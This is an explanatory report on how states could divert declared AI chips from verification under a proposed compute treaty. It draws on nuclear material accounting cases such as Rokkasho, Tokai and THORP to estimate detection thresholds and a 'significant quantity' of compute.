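# Diverting declared AI chips to covert facilities: methods, detection and scale

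## What a compute treaty would count, and what diversion means

A compute treaty is a proposed kind of international agreement under which states would restrain the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by monitoring the chips it runs on. No state has signed one. In the rules researchers have drafted for such a treaty, each state first declares its AI chips to a verifier, which may be an international body or a rival state. The verifier then checks that the chips stay where the state declared them. Diversion means secretly taking chips out of that declared stock and using them where the verifier cannot watch. A state might try it by reporting working chips as broken or stolen, by leaving dummy hardware in their place, or by removing a few at a time. Whether the verifier would notice depends largely on which chips it counts and which events allow a chip to come off the list.

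### AI chips and the case for counting them

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) ties progress in AI directly to the supply of these chips, because a company with more computing power can build better models. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to spend almost $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, and manufacturers are struggling to meet demand.

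These chips differ from gaming graphics cards partly in how fast they can exchange data with one another. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that developers train their most advanced models on hundreds or thousands of linked chips for weeks or months at a time. The physical footprint is large and is nearly the only thing an outsider can observe. A training run with a harmful purpose needs the same hardware as a harmless one and differs at most in its code and data. A finished model is even harder to control, because anyone who has the file can copy it without being detected.

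AI chips cannot be copied, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and very few factories can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to a United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025).

Counting chips also helps when a covert facility is small enough for a search to miss, because a verifier can still try to account for every chip that could fill it. The most detailed treaty text so far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. They think a data center with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

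Chips differ in speed, so the count needs a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second on 16-bit numbers. They also express it as a Total Processing Performance of 15,824, which is 989 trillion operations per second, counted in trillions, multiplied by 16 bits. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which also matters for training, though they think it matters less than arithmetic speed.

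The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach that limit, assuming they work with 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and run at half of their theoretical maximum. At the same rate, 1,600 H100s, or two hundred eight-chip servers, would take about a week if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. Losing track of two hundred servers would therefore be serious, even though one missing server would matter little.

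A chip count is a rough measure of danger because algorithms improve, so a given number of chips can produce a more capable model each year. Shavit also warned in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features that monitoring would need, and that governments might be unable to locate some of these.

### What states would declare

The declared inventory is the list of chips that a state has reported to the verifier, with their identifiers and locations. States already make similar declarations under nuclear nonproliferation treaties. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and how international inspectors regularly check those accounts on site. Its Appendix G adapts the method to AI chips, using at least three layers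 of defence to verify where the chips are and that nobody has tampered with them. Baker's rough calculation puts the direct cost of such inspections at or below what states already accept for nuclear material, if the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centers.

Shavit proposes counting chips for a different reason, which is to make inspections by sampling reliable. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training, but the sample proves little if the company has more chips than it declares. Shavit therefore proposes a directory of chip owners, based on supply-chain monitoring by the countries that produce chips, so that no one can secretly build up an undeclared stock. The directory would serve that purpose well but would work less well against diversion, since a company that moved its own chips to another building would still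 own them. To detect diversion, the verifier needs to know where chips are, as in Baker's system, and when they are moved.

Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for both. It applies to "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips in one place or connected by fast links, with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster also qualifies if its chips have more memory than 16 H100s. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building are a covered cluster. Two such servers have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but a later clause describes exempt clusters as those with less than 16 H100-equivalents. Negotiators would have to settle this ambiguity. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because very few individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, and because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce.

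Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would bring all its covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available". That qualification weakens the register somewhat, because inspectors can count a chip that has no identifier but cannot tell it from another of the same model. The state updates the register at least every 90 days. Before any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, it gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency, the state may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, and the verifier confirms the transfer afterwards. Under Article VI, the verifier follows new chips from fabrication until they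 are installed in a declared cluster.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the newest proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recommendation and expressly not as a prediction. *Plan A* is a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, with supplements on verification and covert AI projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself, outlines how chips would be accounted for. Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. They then move nearly all of them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors may inspect.

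The same blog's follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, describes rules under which chip factories, buyers and data centers would all register with their government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need further permission to resell. Some critics called this a global panopticon. The blogger replies that the United States already treats factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines in much the same way, and that American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and certify their customers' physical security. The comparison is fair on cost and intrusion but less reassuring about diversion, because a pharmacy answers to a government that wants the pills accounted for, while under a compute treaty the government itself may be removing the chips.

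### One data center through a year

All these designs depend on an identity that any warehouse manager would recognise:

*book inventory = opening stock + receipts − recorded removals*

The book inventory is the stock that should be present according to the records. For example, a hypothetical data center starts the year with 128 servers of eight H100s each. During the year it receives 256 chips of a newer model, each twice as fast as an H100.

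| Event | Change in chips | Book inventory (chips) | Book inventory (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January: opening stock | – | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| February: 32 new servers arrive | +256 | 1,280 | 1,536 |
| May: 8 old servers go to another declared site | −64 | 1,216 | 1,472 |
| August: faulty H100s go to a repair depot | −12 | 1,204 | 1,460 |
| October: repaired H100s come back | +11 | 1,215 | 1,471 |
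| November: verifier certifies destruction of dead H100s | −8 | 1,207 | 1,463 |

On 31 December the inspectors count the chips at the site, and this count is the physical inventory. If they find 1,204 chips and the books list 1,207, the site has a chip shortfall of three. The shortfall might come from a clerk's error in May, a box that nobody opened, or diversion.

The two right-hand columns can give different figures for how much is missing. If someone replaces three of the newer chips with three old H100s, the count is still the correct 1,207, but the site has lost three H100-equivalents of capacity. The register therefore has to list chips by type and identifier, and inspectors have to read the labels as well as count the chips.

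The accounts look different for the whole state. The 64 chips that left in May are now on another site's books, and the one H100 still away for repair is on the depot's. Transfers inside the country cancel out, provided that the receiving site enters every chip the sending site has struck off. Only two lines of the table change the national total, the arrival of new chips in February and the destruction in November. (Exports would be a third.)

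The verifier can check receipts much more reliably than removals. It can compare a receipt with the records of the factory that made the chip, which is itself inspected under Article VI. A removal happens inside the state that might be cheating, and often the only witnesses work for that state. The 14-day notice is meant to allow an outside observer to be present. The register alone would not be enough, because it records a site's holdings only every 90 days and not what happens in between.

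### Diversion defined

Diversion is the secret removal of declared chips from monitoring for undeclared use. The chip must already be in the declared inventory, and it must leave the verifier's monitoring. The state must hide the removal or its purpose, and someone must intend to use the chip at a place or for a purpose that the state has not declared. It does not matter how far the chip moves or how long it is gone. A chip that spends six weeks in a covert facility has been diverted even if it returns before the next count.

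Smuggling is the act most easily confused with diversion, partly because export-control specialists also call it "diversion". Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. These chips were diverted from lawful buyers to forbidden ones across a border, but no treaty register had ever listed them. The figures show that large numbers of AI chips can be smuggled despite sales controls, but they are poor evidence of how many could be removed from a data center that foreign inspectors visit. A state can also divert and smuggle chips at the same time, by secretly shipping declared chips to an ally.

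Secret production yields chips that were never on any list, and a verifier would look for it at factories and among the suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Chips that a state owned before the treaty and never declared are a separate problem, because they make the opening inventory false, yet every later account based on it will still balance. Nuclear history suggests taking this possibility seriously, since Baker found that the older system of nuclear safeguards, built around declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though in each case other states discovered the weapons program, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. Plan A also devotes a supplement to covert projects and assumes that a small percentage of existing chips would escape the initial search.

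A state can also leave its chips where it declared them and use them for a training run that the treaty forbids. Even a perfect count of the chips would not detect this, so verifiers would need to examine what the chips compute. For this purpose, Shavit wants chips to keep logs of the models they train.

### Two hard cases

One of the twelve H100s that went for repair in August never came back. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working one until the verifier certifies its destruction, so this one remains on the state's books wherever it is. If it is at the depot waiting for a part, inspectors can see it there and nothing is wrong. If the depot threw it away without telling anyone, the state has broken the disposal rule and has a shortfall of one, but nobody is using the chip and nobody has diverted it. If a technician repaired it and sent it to a covert facility,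 that is diversion. These cases are distinct by definition, but inspectors can't tell the discarded chip from the diverted one using the accounts, because both leave a chip on the books and an empty place on the shelf. Repair shops may also return a different unit, in which case the data center has to record a receipt under a new serial number while the old chip stays on the repairer's list.

In the second case, a declared data center lends eight H100s to a university laboratory that has no others. The laboratory's cluster is below the monitoring threshold, so the chips may lawfully run there unmonitored. The loan is diversion if the state moved the chips without notice, but not if it gave notice and the verifier approved the transfer. An unreported transfer counts as diversion even though the laboratory could have bought eight chips of its own without any obligation to the verifier. A more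 lenient rule would excuse any secret removal that ended in a small enough cluster.

The greater problem arises after a loan is approved. A hundred loans of eight chips each would take 800 H100-equivalents out of monitored facilities, all with the verifier's consent. Scher and colleagues would forbid states to pool or network exempt chips into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or break up clusters to escape the rules. But they would require states to register only the chips in covered clusters, not every loose chip. If a lent chip is removed from the lender's records on the day of the loan, a secret cluster later assembled from lent chips would cause no shortfall in any count, and it would be a case of undeclared chips rather than diversion. If the lender keeps the chip in its records and lists the laboratory as its location, the verifier can ask to see it,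 and its disappearance would count as diversion. The second rule requires a little paperwork but seems clearly better.

### Where a chip can leave the books

A declared chip passes through storage, transit, operation, repair and disposal, some of them more than once. The verifier has a different kind of evidence at each stage.

Spare and retired chips are stored with the power off, so they cannot respond to a remote query and somebody has to check them in person. A chip in transit may be on nobody's list for some days, after the sender has removed it and before the recipient has added it. Article V lets the verifier demand chain-of-custody records for that interval. Diverting a chip that is in operation is riskier for the cheat, because other people and machines rely on its work, and its absence needs either an explanation or a substitute in the rack. Repair provides an explanation, since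 a chip under repair is expected to be away for an uncertain length of time.

Disposal is the point of diversion most worth guarding, because a false record of destruction hides the missing chips from every later count. The record lowers the book inventory by the same amount as the diversion lowers the physical inventory, so the two still match. A chip diverted at one of the other points stays on the state's books, and a thorough enough count will eventually show that it is missing.

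## How nuclear inspectors treat material that cannot be accounted for

The closest existing practice to a chip count is the accounting of uranium and plutonium under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not taking material from them to make weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's book inventory with its physical inventory and call the difference material unaccounted for (MUF). Unlike chips, which can be counted exactly, the plutonium in a plant's pipes and tanks cannot be measured exactly, so a plant that appears to be three kilograms short may have lost nothing. The agency therefore needs rules for how large a shortfall should raise an alarm, and how soon.

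### The material balance

The definition of MUF comes from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for the inspection agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Specialists know it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. In the current edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) writes the definition as an equation:

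*MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE*

PB and PE are the physical inventories at the beginning and end of the period, X is everything added and Y is everything removed. The part in brackets is the book inventory, as for the data center. Each account covers a "material balance area", which is a plant or a section of a plant with its own books, and runs from one physical inventory to the next, usually for about a year. Suppose a plant begins with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, so the books show 400 kg. MUF is 15 kg if the operator finds 385 kg, and −10 kg if the operator finds 410 kg. Negative values also occur, and mean that the plant has apparently gained plutonium.

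The closing inventory of one period becomes the opening inventory of the next, so the missing 15 kg does not appear in the following year's balance. This is one reason to also keep a running total of MUF, especially to detect someone who takes small amounts for years.

Under INFCIRC/153, the agency's technical conclusion for each area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy. Inspectors do not have to establish whether anyone took the material or who did.

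The limits of accuracy are wide in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. The operator estimates the plutonium in a tank by weighing the liquid or measuring its volume, then analysing a small sample, and each step adds some error. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) lists other ordinary causes of material unaccounted for (MUF): powder clings to equipment and settles in cracks and pores, scrap and waste pile up in forms that are hard to measure, and some operators are incompetent. The paper also lists diversion and theft, which inspectors cannot distinguish from the other causes using the MUF figure alone.

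The IAEA expresses the combined error as σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF. In an honest plant, about two thirds of the results would lie within one standard deviation of zero and about 95% within two. If the errors in the four terms are independent of one another, their squares add up:

*σMUF² = σPB² + σX² + σY² + σPE²*

Taking more measurements reduces only part of this error. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* distinguishes random errors, which differ from one measurement to the next, from systematic errors, which repeat. Suppose 8,000 kg of plutonium arrives in 1,000 batches of 8 kg. If each measurement has a random error of 1%, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is uncertain by about 2.5 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument reads 1% too high every time, the total is 80 kg too high.

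For a whole material balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plutonium fuel fabrication plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. It expects 4% for a separate scrap store and 25% for a waste store. These values are based on operating experience in the 1970s.

### How much matters, and how soon

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium below 20%, which a state would have to enrich further, the threshold is 75 kg of uranium-235.

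The deadlines for detection depend on what the IAEA calls conversion time, the time it would take to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The last column lists the goals reported in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005).

| Diverted material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
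| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in spent fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For the most dangerous materials, inspectors could detect an abrupt removal within the one-month goal and still be too late, since a state might finish the metal parts in under a month. But the conversion times assume that the state has already built every workshop it needs and rehearsed with substitute materials. They also leave out transport and the final assembly of the weapon. For a gradual removal, Kuperman and colleagues give a goal of one year from the start. Lyman adds that the agency may extend its deadlines in states where it has concluded there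 are no undeclared nuclear activities.

Every measurement is uncertain, so the agency also needs to decide how sure it wants to be. In the 1970s its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false alarm probability below 5%. Some critics object that this lets 5 to 10% of diversions go unnoticed. Lyman argued in 2005 that since the attacks of September 2001 most people had come to accept occasional false alarms in exchange for stricter airport screening, and that the standards for plutonium should become stricter too. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

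### Why a large plant cannot meet the goal

The standard example is the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan, which is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that, or 8,000 kg, is plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who once led the IAEA's safeguards project there, used these figures in a 2009 report that Kuperman and colleagues quote. A measurement uncertainty of 1% gives a standard deviation of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

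The inspectors first choose an alarm level. If the plant is honest, MUF varies around zero, and in a normal distribution only 5% of results are more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. An alarm at 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg therefore gives a false alarm probability of 5%. If somebody removes plutonium, MUF varies around the amount removed instead. For 95% of the results to exceed 132 kg, that amount has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is then:

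*3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities*

Smaller losses are much harder to detect:

| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

Diverting 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, raises the chance of an alarm by only one percentage point. Inspectors could lower the alarm level to 8 kg, but the alarm would then go off in about 46% of years when nothing had been diverted, and they would still miss half of all 8 kg diversions. To detect that amount at the recommended probabilities, they would need to reduce the standard deviation of the measurement error to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium passing through the plant.

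Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington. He calculated a minimum detectable loss of 246 kg for Rokkasho, which is a little lower than 263 kg because it corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg rather than 8,000 kg. Miller thought it fair to judge the agency by its own detection goals, partly because accounts good enough to meet them would also deter theft by employees.

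According to Lyman, the agency acknowledged that it could not detect one significant quantity at such plants and judged them by an "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments could achieve. By 1991 the agency had dropped this goal from its criteria. Some saw this as a move to stricter standards, while Lyman suspected that the change hid an embarrassing number.

Miller wrote that more accurate measurement, more frequent balances and better assays of waste could change his conclusion. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives a measurement uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, the same figure Miller used. Johnson considered 0.7 or 0.8% possible at Rokkasho but acknowledged in 2006 that even this would fall far short of the goal. At those values the minimum detectable loss would be 184 to 211 kg. Waste remains a problem because the newer neutron counters work worst on the contaminated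 mixtures it usually contains.

More frequent balances could in principle detect smaller losses, but they are hard to carry out accurately in a large plant. In one week the plant would handle about 154 kg of plutonium, and an uncertainty of 1% on that is only 1.5 kg. Multiplied by 3.29, this gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller showed that weekly inventories could reveal an abrupt diversion of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, because workers have to clean out the equipment first. The alternative, near-real-time accountancy, measures the plutonium while it is still in the process. Kuperman and colleagues report that one such system at Rokkasho has an uncertainty of 6%. If 100 kg were in the process at both the beginning and end of the week, and the two measurement errors were independent, the detectable loss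 would rise from 5 kg to about 28 kg. Weekly tests at a 5% false alarm probability would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

The agency also replies that it does not rely on accounts alone. Johnson wrote that it requires additional measures because of the 80 kg uncertainty, and that inspectors could carry out many of them during random visits at short notice. Seals on tanks can reveal an unauthorised withdrawal, and cameras can record spent fuel entering the plant. A state would also need somewhere to process stolen material, so inspectors can search for undeclared plants. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that these measures make up for weak accounts, because cameras cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps, inspectors may not find every secret plant, and the state may process the material in another country.

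Miller's arithmetic still holds for a plant that balances its material accounts once a year. But it overestimates how much a state could actually remove, because it ignores the seals, cameras and visits. Those measures depend on cooperation, and the team that designed the system for Rokkasho called "open and full cooperation" the most important factor in its success. A state that is secretly diverting plutonium is unlikely to cooperate in that way. Rokkasho has not yet settled in practice how well the measures work, either. Japan recovered no additional plutonium from reprocessing in 2025, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

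### Plutonium dust at Tokai

At the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai, north of Tokyo, plutonium that no one had diverted went missing for years because it remained in the equipment. The plant made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, and its workers handled the powder in sealed chambers called gloveboxes. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator, a government-funded corporation called PNC, noticed that plutonium was sticking inside the gloveboxes. PNC and the American laboratory at Los Alamos developed a system to measure this residue, or "holdup", without taking the gloveboxes apart. Its measurements were uncertain by about 15%.

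By 1994 MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. Even if all of it was holdup, the inspectors could not rule out a diversion, since 15% of 69 kg is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* put the amount at 70 kg, enough for nine bombs. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had gathered as dust in 17 gloveboxes. According to WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a PNC spokesman told reporters that the corporation had never expected so much to stay in the production line.

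PNC shut the plant and replaced the old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, although Kuperman and colleagues note that this was still above one significant quantity. Recovering the plutonium was strong evidence that most of it had never left the plant. But the work took more than two years from the public disclosure, while the goal is to detect a diversion within one month.

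The delay also caused diplomatic problems for the IAEA, which was then pressing North Korea over suspected diversion. In a statement that the IAEA (1994) circulated to its members, a North Korean spokesman accused the agency of partiality for not questioning the plutonium found in Japan. Inspectors had good technical reasons to treat the cases differently, but a long unexplained shortfall in a trusted country made those reasons harder to defend.

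Holdup is easy to underestimate. When a similar plant at Cadarache in France closed in 2004, its operator estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium was left in the gloveboxes. In October 2009, two weeks into a clean-up, workers had already collected 22 kg, and the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg. Holdup can also appear later as a gain in the inventory. Most of Japan's MUF in 2004 was material stuck in gloveboxes, according to CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, and it was added back to the inventory once new instruments could measure it.

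Scrap caused a separate problem at Tokai. According to press reports in the 1990s, it contained between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure to measure well. If the amount was 150 kg and the measurement uncertainty was 10%, the standard deviation would be 15 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if at least 49 kg, about six significant quantities, were taken.

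A third discrepancy, at the older reprocessing plant on the same site, is easy to confuse with the glovebox case. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plutonium extracted there since 1977 was 206 kg short (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003), nearly 3% of the plant's estimated total. The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted any (UN News, 2003). Months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questioned how Japan could know the figures so precisely when plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

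### The THORP leak

THORP was a reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England. In 2005 its operator discovered that 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, had leaked onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, trace the leak to a tank in which staff weighed dissolved spent fuel and measured its plutonium. The tank hung from supports and moved whenever a jet stirred its contents. A 1997 modification had removed a part that restrained the tank, and the repeated movement slowly broke a pipe that fed it.

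The leak began by August 2004 and possibly in July, according to the US Department of Energy, and the pipe seems to have broken badly in mid-January 2005. In March the plant's safeguards department noticed an anomaly in the accounts. The operator found the leak on 20 April. By then 83,000 litres of liquid had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium as well as the plutonium. A few months after the discovery, Lyman gave estimates of 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium.

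The position of the break made the loss harder to find. The liquid escaped before it reached the tank where the plant first measured it carefully, so the missing plutonium never entered the measured stock. It appeared as a shipper/receiver difference, the gap between what a sender declares and what the recipient measures. In the IAEA's example, a drum declared at 100 kg contains 95 kg on arrival. Some difference is normal because the amount of plutonium sent to a reprocessing plant in spent fuel is an estimate. THORP's accounts also depended on laboratory samples and long calculations, which could take more than a month after each processing campaign.

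Other warnings had come earlier. A sample from August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre in a place where there should have been none, but staff disagreed about whose job it was to act on the results. The gauge that should have detected the liquid had a stuck float. It had been signalling a "low" alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000, and the operators had come to tolerate it.

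The accounts revealed a loss that the safety equipment missed, although, as Livens and Bodel point out, they were kept to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to detect leaks. Lyman, and Kuperman and colleagues, criticize how long detection took. Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, was responsible for safeguards at THORP and had the same one-month goal as the IAEA, but it gave no warning either. In 2001 staff from Euratom and the operator had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at the plant, a claim Lyman called a bluff.

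The delay is serious evidence against that claim, and against relying on frequent balances that exist mainly in a conference paper. It is weaker evidence that a thief could have succeeded, because the liquid was highly radioactive and stayed behind heavy shielding, and the operator later pumped it back into the plant. But nobody at THORP was trying to falsify the records, and a state that did so would probably have taken longer to catch.

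### Sites where inspectors can count

All these difficulties arise in what the IAEA calls bulk handling, which is work with loose material such as liquid, gas or powder. At a nuclear power station, by contrast, fuel arrives as assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods, and each assembly remains a separate object from delivery until storage after use. Under IAEA rules, MUF should be zero in areas that hold only such items. Any other result indicates a problem, perhaps only a mistake in the accounts, and inspectors should investigate it.

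Suppose a storage pond should hold 1,000 spent fuel assemblies and one is missing. The loss is 0.1% of the stock, the same proportion as 8 kg of plutonium out of 8,000 kg. Losing that 8 kg would barely change the chance of an alarm at the reprocessing plant, but a careful count at the pond would reveal the missing assembly without a statistical test. By Lyman's figures, two spent assemblies from a common type of reactor contain about one significant quantity of plutonium, so a count can detect the loss of about half a significant quantity.

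Inspectors can easily repeat a count, but they can't always be present, so they use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. A reactor may run for 18 months between refuellings with its core closed. If the inspectors' seal on the core is intact at the annual inventory, they don't have to examine the fuel then, and they check it when the operator next opens the core. In storage ponds, they can look for the faint blue glow that spent fuel produces in water, which helps them tell real fuel from other objects. Seals and cameras are much more useful at reactors and storage ponds than in a reprocessing plant, because there are few ways in and out and a fuel assembly is too large to remove through a pipe.

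Accounts that show no missing material are convincing only if the inspectors counted the right things at the right time. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site during an inspection, overstating shipments or discards, and replacing missing material with dummy fuel. To catch false transfers, the agency matches shipments against receipts and reports the results to states twice a year.

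Whether material needs bulk or item accounting depends on its form, and one plant can need both. A fuel factory presses powder into pellets, loads the pellets into rods and joins the rods into assemblies. Its MUF arises among the powder and scrap, while inspectors can count the finished assemblies as items.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) applies the item approach to data centers. States give the IAEA a physical inventory listing, which records each item of nuclear material in an area, with its type, quantity, form and location. Krawec proposes an equivalent for AI hardware, a confidential list of the chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in each data center. Krawec rates the proposal's current feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

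## What it means for a chip to be missing

The chip shortfall is the number of chips on a site's books that nobody can show to exist. It is the counterpart of "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards. Inspectors can count chips as they count fuel assemblies in a storage pond, so an honest site should have a shortfall of zero.

Inspectors can count chips, so in principle they can detect the loss of a single one. If they could only measure the stock as well as they measure plutonium at Rokkasho, with a standard deviation of 1%, the smallest loss they could reliably detect in a hypothetical state with one million H100s would be about 32,900 chips. People do miscount, and clerks sometimes enter the same delivery twice, but inspectors can correct these mistakes by going back to check.

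### How an exact count can still mislead

Suppose a data center's register lists 1,207 chips and inspectors count 1,207, but three serial numbers in the register are not on the racks and three on the racks are not in the register. Comparing totals would show nothing missing. Plutonium accounting has to rely on totals, because one kilogram is like any other and a gain in one tank offsets a loss in another. Because chips have serial numbers, inspectors can report that three declared chips are missing and that three undeclared ones are present. The extra chips may be unrecorded replacements from a repair shop, or they may come from a stock that the state never declared, which would be at least as serious as the missing chips.

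A chip can also be present but not work. Inspectors who only read labels will count a dead chip as a working one, and the site will have the right number of chips but less computing capacity than its register lists. Inspectors would have to run the chip to know that it works.

The number of missing chips also depends on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a single rack with 18 trays and 72 GPUs. Each GPU contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, so the rack has 144 dies. A customs form may list racks, while a sales ledger lists GPUs and a factory's records list dies. Scher and colleagues use "server" for both the whole rack and a box of eight H100s. If one office enters "one server" for a rack and another takes that to mean eight chips, the second office's count will omit 64 GPUs that nobody has moved. A sensible unit is the smallest part that somebody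 could remove and use elsewhere, though counting at that level means opening the trays.

Omissions from the opening inventory cause a different kind of error, because a chip that was never recorded cannot later be counted as missing. How much this matters depends on how many chips a state would need to do something dangerous.

### A significant quantity of compute

The IAEA sets its significant quantities by the material needed for one bomb. The nearest equivalent for chips is the number that could carry out a forbidden training run before anyone noticed they had gone:

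*chips needed = FLOP limit ÷ (useful speed of one chip × time before detection)*

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training runs to 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). It assumes that chips run at half their theoretical maximum speed, at which an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The longest interval between updates of the treaty's register is 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. One H100 performs 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so a state would need about 129 of them, or about 16 eight-chip servers, to reach the limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, it would need about 12,900 chips.

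| Time before detection | Chips to reach 10²⁴ | Chips to reach 10²⁵ | Chips to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,653 | 16,534 | 165,344 |
| 30 days | 386 | 3,858 | 38,580 |
| 90 days | 129 | 1,286 | 12,860 |
| 1 year | 32 | 317 | 3,171 |
| 2 years | 16 | 159 | 1,585 |

Each number in a column represents the same amount of work. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 11,600 chip-days, which a state can supply with many chips for a short time or a few for a long time. A state with half the plutonium for a bomb can't make up the shortfall by keeping it twice as long, so the IAEA can set the quantity and the deadline separately. For chips, the verifier sets both when it decides how often to inspect. With monthly checks, it could concentrate on losses of several hundred chips, but with yearly checks it would have to detect the loss of four servers.

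Ninety days is probably too short for the draft treaty. The state writes the register and will presumably leave diverted chips on it. The period therefore lasts until inspectors check the place where the chips should be, or obtain remote proof, and somebody acts on the result. If inspectors came every 90 days and needed another 30 to resolve a discrepancy, the significant quantity would fall from 129 to about 96.

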